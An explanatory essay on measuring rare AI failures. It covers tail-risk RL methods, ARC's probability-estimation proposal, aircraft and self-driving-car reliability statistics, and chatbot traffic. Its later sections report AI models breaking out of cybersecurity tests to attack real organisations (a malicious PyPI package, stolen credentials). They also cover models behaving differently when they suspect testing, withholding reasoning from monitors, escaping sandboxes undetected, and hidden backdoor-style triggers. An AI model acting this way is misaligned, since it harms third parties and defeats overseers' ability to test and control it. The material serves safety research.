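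ESPG instead limits how far the weights move, regardless of the prompts. For small changes, a KL penalty mainly restricts movement in directions that affect answers to the training prompts, so the weights can move a long way in other directions with little penalty. ESPG pulls the weights back towards their original values equally in all directions. One can calculate a limit on the change in the unsafe rate from this only by knowing how sharply that rate responds to the weights, which Latif and colleagues did not measure. Such a limit would restrict improvements as much as damage.

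### Tail-aware reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods for safety usually limit an agent's average cost, where cost measures harm or the risk of it. An agent can meet such a limit and still have a few disastrous episodes. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trained agents with seven methods on five simulated tasks, for 175 runs. In 18 runs, the final agent met the limit on average but exceeded it in the worst 5% of episodes.

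Each agent was tested in 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. A failure that occurs in one episode in 100, on average, has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20. Even if none of the 20 fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 14%. Averaging over the five agents per method and task makes the comparison between methods somewhat more reliable, but it provides little information about failures much rarer than one in 100.

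BCPPO, Hou and colleagues' own method, trains five networks to predict future cost and penalises actions on which their predictions disagree, rather than estimating the tail directly during training. Disagreement can be a sign of missing data. When Hou and colleagues removed one region from the networks' training data, disagreement in that region rose by more than when they removed the same amount of data elsewhere. The penalty is useful because it does not require a failure to occur first. But it applies only to actions the agent tries in training, and the networks may all agree on a wrong prediction. Hou and colleagues state that disagreement is not a failure probability and that the method gives no safety guarantee.

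The penalty also switches off whenever the method's controller sets the weight on average cost to zero. In one task, that weight was positive in only 0.1% of recorded updates, so the penalty can hardly explain the results there. Across all the tasks, no other method had both a higher average reward and a lower cost in the worst episodes, but in most comparisons the other method did better on one of the two.

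*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour, and uses the difference to calculate an upper bound on a measure of risk. If the bound is within a set budget, the next update increases reward; otherwise, it reduces cost and ignores reward. The comparison doesn't require a formula for the agent's cost distribution or a curve fitted to rare disasters.

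Late in training on a navigation task, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes stayed within the cost limit, compared with 25.8% for a standard method that limits average cost. A method that models the tail explicitly reached 98.8%, but its average reward in those episodes was less than half of SteinGate's. SteinGate therefore reduced common violations considerably without making the agent as cautious as the tail-modeling method did.

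Chemingui and colleagues report that the method still worked on another task with only 8, 16 or 32 cost samples per round of training. Samples this small can reveal frequent violations but usually miss rare ones. With eight samples, an agent that exceeds the limit in 1% of episodes shows no violation in 92% of rounds. The theoretical guarantee allows for sampling error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so certifying a risk of one in a million would take a great many episodes. A whole training run contains many more episodes than one round, but the agent changes between rounds, so they are not a sample of the final agent's behavior.

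### Training against an estimated probability

All these methods need either an example of the failure or a sign of it in the data. The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind Wu and Hilton's experiments, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that neither may be available for some of the most serious failures. The paper's main example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. Testers can search for inputs that lead to such a suggestion and train on what they find, but users may try inputs that no tester thought of, and attackers may search with more resources than the testers.

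The model might also avoid harmful behaviour when it suspects a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can easily write a false date in a prompt, but the model may wait for evidence that is harder to fake.

The Center's proposal is for testers to look for a distribution of inputs instead of a single bad input. One simple version works like this:

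1. The testers choose a normal distribution over the model's inputs, defined by its mean and covariance.
2. At each layer of the network, a calculation approximates the resulting activations by another normal distribution.
3. The last layers belong to a second network that detects catastrophic actions. The calculation gives an estimated probability that this detector raises an alarm.
4. The testers adjust the input distribution to raise the estimate, and the developer trains the model to lower it.

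The estimate can be far smaller than any probability that sampling could measure. If a catastrophe requires 20 independent features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, its probability is 10^-40. The developer could train the model to lower this estimate without ever seeing a catastrophic input.

The Center thinks rough estimates would be enough to expose a model that is only pretending to be safe. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, though perhaps too rarely for any search to find these mistakes. A harmless model would almost never produce a complex harmful plan by accident, so even a very inaccurate estimate could distinguish the two.

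The Center also describes serious problems with its methods. One version finds features of the activations by minimising a KL divergence. Because KL divergence is an average, the method may leave out a feature that matters only in rare cases, such as one that marks lethal actions. The Center says it still needs a measure that is more sensitive to such cases.

Treating each layer separately can also give badly wrong answers. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but if the approximation can't capture the function, it treats the results as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

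### Objections to the proposal

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises several objections in *Low Probability Estimation*. Matolcsi thinks simple versions of the idea deserve experiments but is pessimistic about the more ambitious plan. The piece is part of a series that ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Because the estimate can be wrong, training may lower it without making the failure rarer. In the earlier example, two independent signals are each high in one run in 10,000, so the estimated and true probabilities that both are high are 10^-8. Training might make high values of each signal ten times rarer but cause them to occur in the same runs. An estimate that assumes independence would then fall to 10^-10, while the true probability would rise to 10^-5.

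Matolcsi also doubts that testers could describe a distribution of realistic inputs that includes the trigger. In an example from Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The testers cannot produce these factors, although the model could easily check them. If the testers fill the prompt with random numbers of the right length, the probability of including a correct factor is below 10^-300. By the identity for rare events, the triggering inputs are therefore about 700 nats from the testers' distribution. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would hardly change when the developer removed this behaviour, so it would provide almost no signal for training.

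A commenter on *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that the model might run several checks before acting. All of them pass when the factors are correct, but an estimator that treats the checks as independent multiplies their small probabilities, so its underestimate grows exponentially with the number of checks. To avoid this, the estimator would have to account for the fact that every check depends on whether the factors are correct.

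Others in the discussion asked whether the catastrophe detector would be reliable enough, and why a developer should not simply run it while the model is in use. The Center's side replied that the detector might be enough if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any given catastrophe. Training can make use of a detector that weak, whereas a monitor with the same chance would miss nearly everything. Blocking an action may also be dangerous in some situations, so the developer would need a model that is already safe.

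The Center hopes that its estimates can at least reflect what the model has learned about when it would act. Matolcsi still found this standard unclear after a year at the Center. In the discussion, the Center's side agreed that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". A researcher who has returned to the Center wrote in 2026, under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that the Center now had much clearer and more testable answers to most of the questions in another part of Matolcsi's critique.

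Few experiments have tested training against rare failures. Quadratic logit decomposition is an early method that takes a similar approach, but neither of the studies that tested it trained a model against its estimates. Schwarzer and Niekum did train models to have forecastable tails, but their training data included examples of the rare inputs.

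## What records from deployed systems can show

A deployed system may handle more inputs in a day than its developer could test in a year. Long before chatbots existed, engineers who build aircraft software and driverless cars asked how much they could prove from a record of use.

### Aircraft software

A common target for the most critical aircraft software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or about 340 years for a thousand computers running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, still required too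 much testing.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, running several versions of a program written by separate teams. Suppose two versions each fail with probability 10^-5 in any hour. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability 10^-10, and 300,000 hours of testing each version would be enough. But both teams may misread the same ambiguous instruction. If one failure in a thousand is shared, the joint probability is about 10^-8, ten times the target. Testing the versions together to show that they meet the target again takes three billion hours.

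Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. This is because, if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Even that estimate assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. Some critical aircraft software has a maintenance mode that ordinary operation never enters, so years of faultless flights provide no information about that mode.

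### Driverless cars

For cars, the best-known calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives its inputs: a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the number of miles that a driverless fleet must cover without a death to show that its death rate is no higher is

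n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10^-8) = 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. GlobalSpec reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers needs many more miles to demonstrate it, because some deaths will occur. If its death rate is 20% below the human rate, it has only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. RAND estimates that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, in which such a fleet would have about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for zero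 to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact probability of seeing no deaths. It matters little for the 5-billion-mile figure, because with 43 expected deaths the normal approximation is off by only a few percent.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. But the calculation requires that nobody dies in those miles, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

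It has driven enough to show a difference in less severe crashes. These approximate counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |

Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit for the expected number is below eight. If the human figure of 58 is right, that means a reduction of at least 87%. Data from one city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none 15% of the time.

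Injuries provide evidence faster than deaths because they are much more common. RAND put the American rates in 2015 at 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about 70 injuries for each death.

The human figures are uncertain too. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be about 700 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A national death rate that includes motorways and country roads is therefore a poor benchmark for them, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

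Waymo also combines the records of all its software versions. A version in use for three months would cover about 52 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes but, at the national rate, only 0.6 deaths. Waymo would notice within weeks if an update made serious crashes as frequent as they are for human drivers, but the record of earlier versions would provide no warning if the update created a rare way of killing someone.

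### Counting failures in a chatbot's traffic

A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day and fails on one in a million produces about a thousand failures a day. If the developer could recognise every failure, one day's traffic would be enough to measure the rate to within about 6%, and three days without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion. No test set is close to this size, and the queries come from real users.

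The difficulty is recognising the failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from real traffic for three kinds of conversation, and describes an update to the model GPT-5 that improved its answers. The table compares the drop in unsatisfactory answers on OpenAI's difficult tests, calculated from its scores before and after the update, with the drop it estimated in real traffic:

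| Sign in the conversation | Users per week | Messages | Drop on tests | Drop in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 94% | 80% |

With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% was over a million people a week, as TechBriefly (2025) noted. These shares measure how often users show signs of distress, not how often the model answers badly. If the model gave bad answers to 1% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, its failure probability over all messages would be five in a million, or 5,000 bad answers a day at a billion messages a day. OpenAI published how much the rate of bad answers fell but not the rate itself, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual number of bad answers.

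The tests cannot supply the missing rate. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For two of the three topics, the apparent improvement was also larger on the tests than in the traffic.

OpenAI compares finding these conversations to screening for a rare disease. About 100 in every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,090 messages per million, and only 8% of those would be real cases. If an update then halved the false alarms, the number of flagged messages would fall by 46%, even though users had not changed. Clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a bad answer is also hard to define.

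Even so, the figures make a reduction of about two thirds plausible. OpenAI found the improvement in traffic and in its automated tests, and in a separate comparison clinicians counted 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than from an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had enough examples to define the problem, train on it and measure the result within months because people in crisis had already received the earlier answers.

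Deployment records omit failures that users do not report or that a detector does not recognise. If a detector catches a share s of failures and finds none in n uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. With a detector that catches one failure in a hundred, a billion uses with no detected failures provide as much evidence as ten million fully checked uses with none. The developer has to estimate s from known failures, which may be easier to detect than unknown ones.

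### Incidents in 2026

A failure can be extremely rare in the records and still be likely once the right conditions arise, as a case from 2026 shows. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident that the first review had missed.

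In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

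Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious.

The failure rate depends almost entirely on the denominator. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. The first three involved six runs, or one in 23,500 of the test runs in the original review. When Anthropic simulated a similar test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure is probably too high for any real setting, because the automated tester actively tried to provoke harmful behaviour and the environment really was a simulation.

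A separate incident supports the view that the conditions matter more than the overall rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 36%, but even the lower end is millions of times higher than one in 69 million.

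All these incidents occurred in tests with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But Anthropic had not anticipated them in its testing before release, which never included a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. This gap is a real example of the missing component from the discussion of forecasting.

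Once Anthropic knew about the situation, it could produce as many examples as it wanted. In the simulated test, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for stopping. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave some of these tasks out of the original training.

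The incidents also show why a clean monitoring record can mislead. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged the PyPI attack. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because the model's claims about a simulation made them look harmless. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. So the faulty reasoning that accompanied the attack would also have kept much of it out of the monitor's record.

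Some failures also occur before a model reaches the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught another incident that summer, in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Records of public use would also have started too late to show it.

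### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, test results may not predict its behavior in real use, even on identical inputs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

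A model may behave no differently when it considers that it might be in a test. But suppose it does, and a developer has 100,000 such runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability would normally be 0.003%. If only the other 4% of runs represented real use, the bound would rest on 4,000 runs and be 0.075%, which is 25 times higher. Even that bound would be too low if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing it down.

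Other measurements try to capture how awareness of a test affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in its audit transcripts. In 43% of them, a judge found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic published neither the direction nor the size of the influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for transcripts in which an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. The 29% and 43% figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

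A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. But suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour, as when Mythos 5 attacked real systems while its reasoning described them as simulated. The later models in Anthropic's simulations took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested.

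Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Their recommendation seems right. A failure in a test shows that the model is capable of such behaviour, but a clean result may show only that it recognised the test.

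Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem because the inputs are genuine, but the model may still detect the monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored. AISI again switched off the safeguards when it tested Mythos 5.2 in its weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do). The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did attempt to escape, it succeeded 45% of the time without triggering an alarm from a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all Mythos 5.2 runs.

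### Which harms developers can learn from in use

Deployment is a good source of evidence about harms that happen often and do limited damage each time. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that if driverless cars were widespread, they would cover more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's clumsy answers, which a developer can count, correct and count again.

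Releasing a model in stages reduces the harm done before a developer learns of a failure. Suppose a developer starts with 1% of a service that handles a billion queries a day, and needs a day to notice a problem and withdraw the model. A failure with probability 10^-6 then occurs about ten times, instead of about a thousand times under a full release. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends shifting the emphasis of control towards staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling, while still testing models before release.

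Staging does not help when even one failure is unacceptable. The first failure comes after about a million uses on average, however quickly the developer reaches that number. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model will average less than one failure over the next year takes about three years of use at the same rate without a failure. By then, users will have changed, and the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

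Near misses may give an earlier warning. Serious injuries on the road are much more common than deaths, and a model that probes the limits of its sandbox may do so many times before it causes major damage. But near misses are a useful warning only if they have the same causes as the disaster. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because counting only the injuries would make a system that caused deaths but few serious injuries look safer than it is. Similarly, a language model that fails only on requests in a cipher may produce no near misses.

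Developers can also test a system on disasters that have already happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its own system would have driven. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This gave Waymo evidence about fatal situations without having to drive hundreds of millions of miles to encounter them. However, the results depend on an accurate simulation, and the system may fail in ways that human drivers do not.

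Road deaths are common enough to leave many records. No comparable records exist for catastrophes caused by AI, so testers have to imagine them. Anthropic's testers had not imagined a model with an impossible task and an open internet connection until after its models had attacked real companies.
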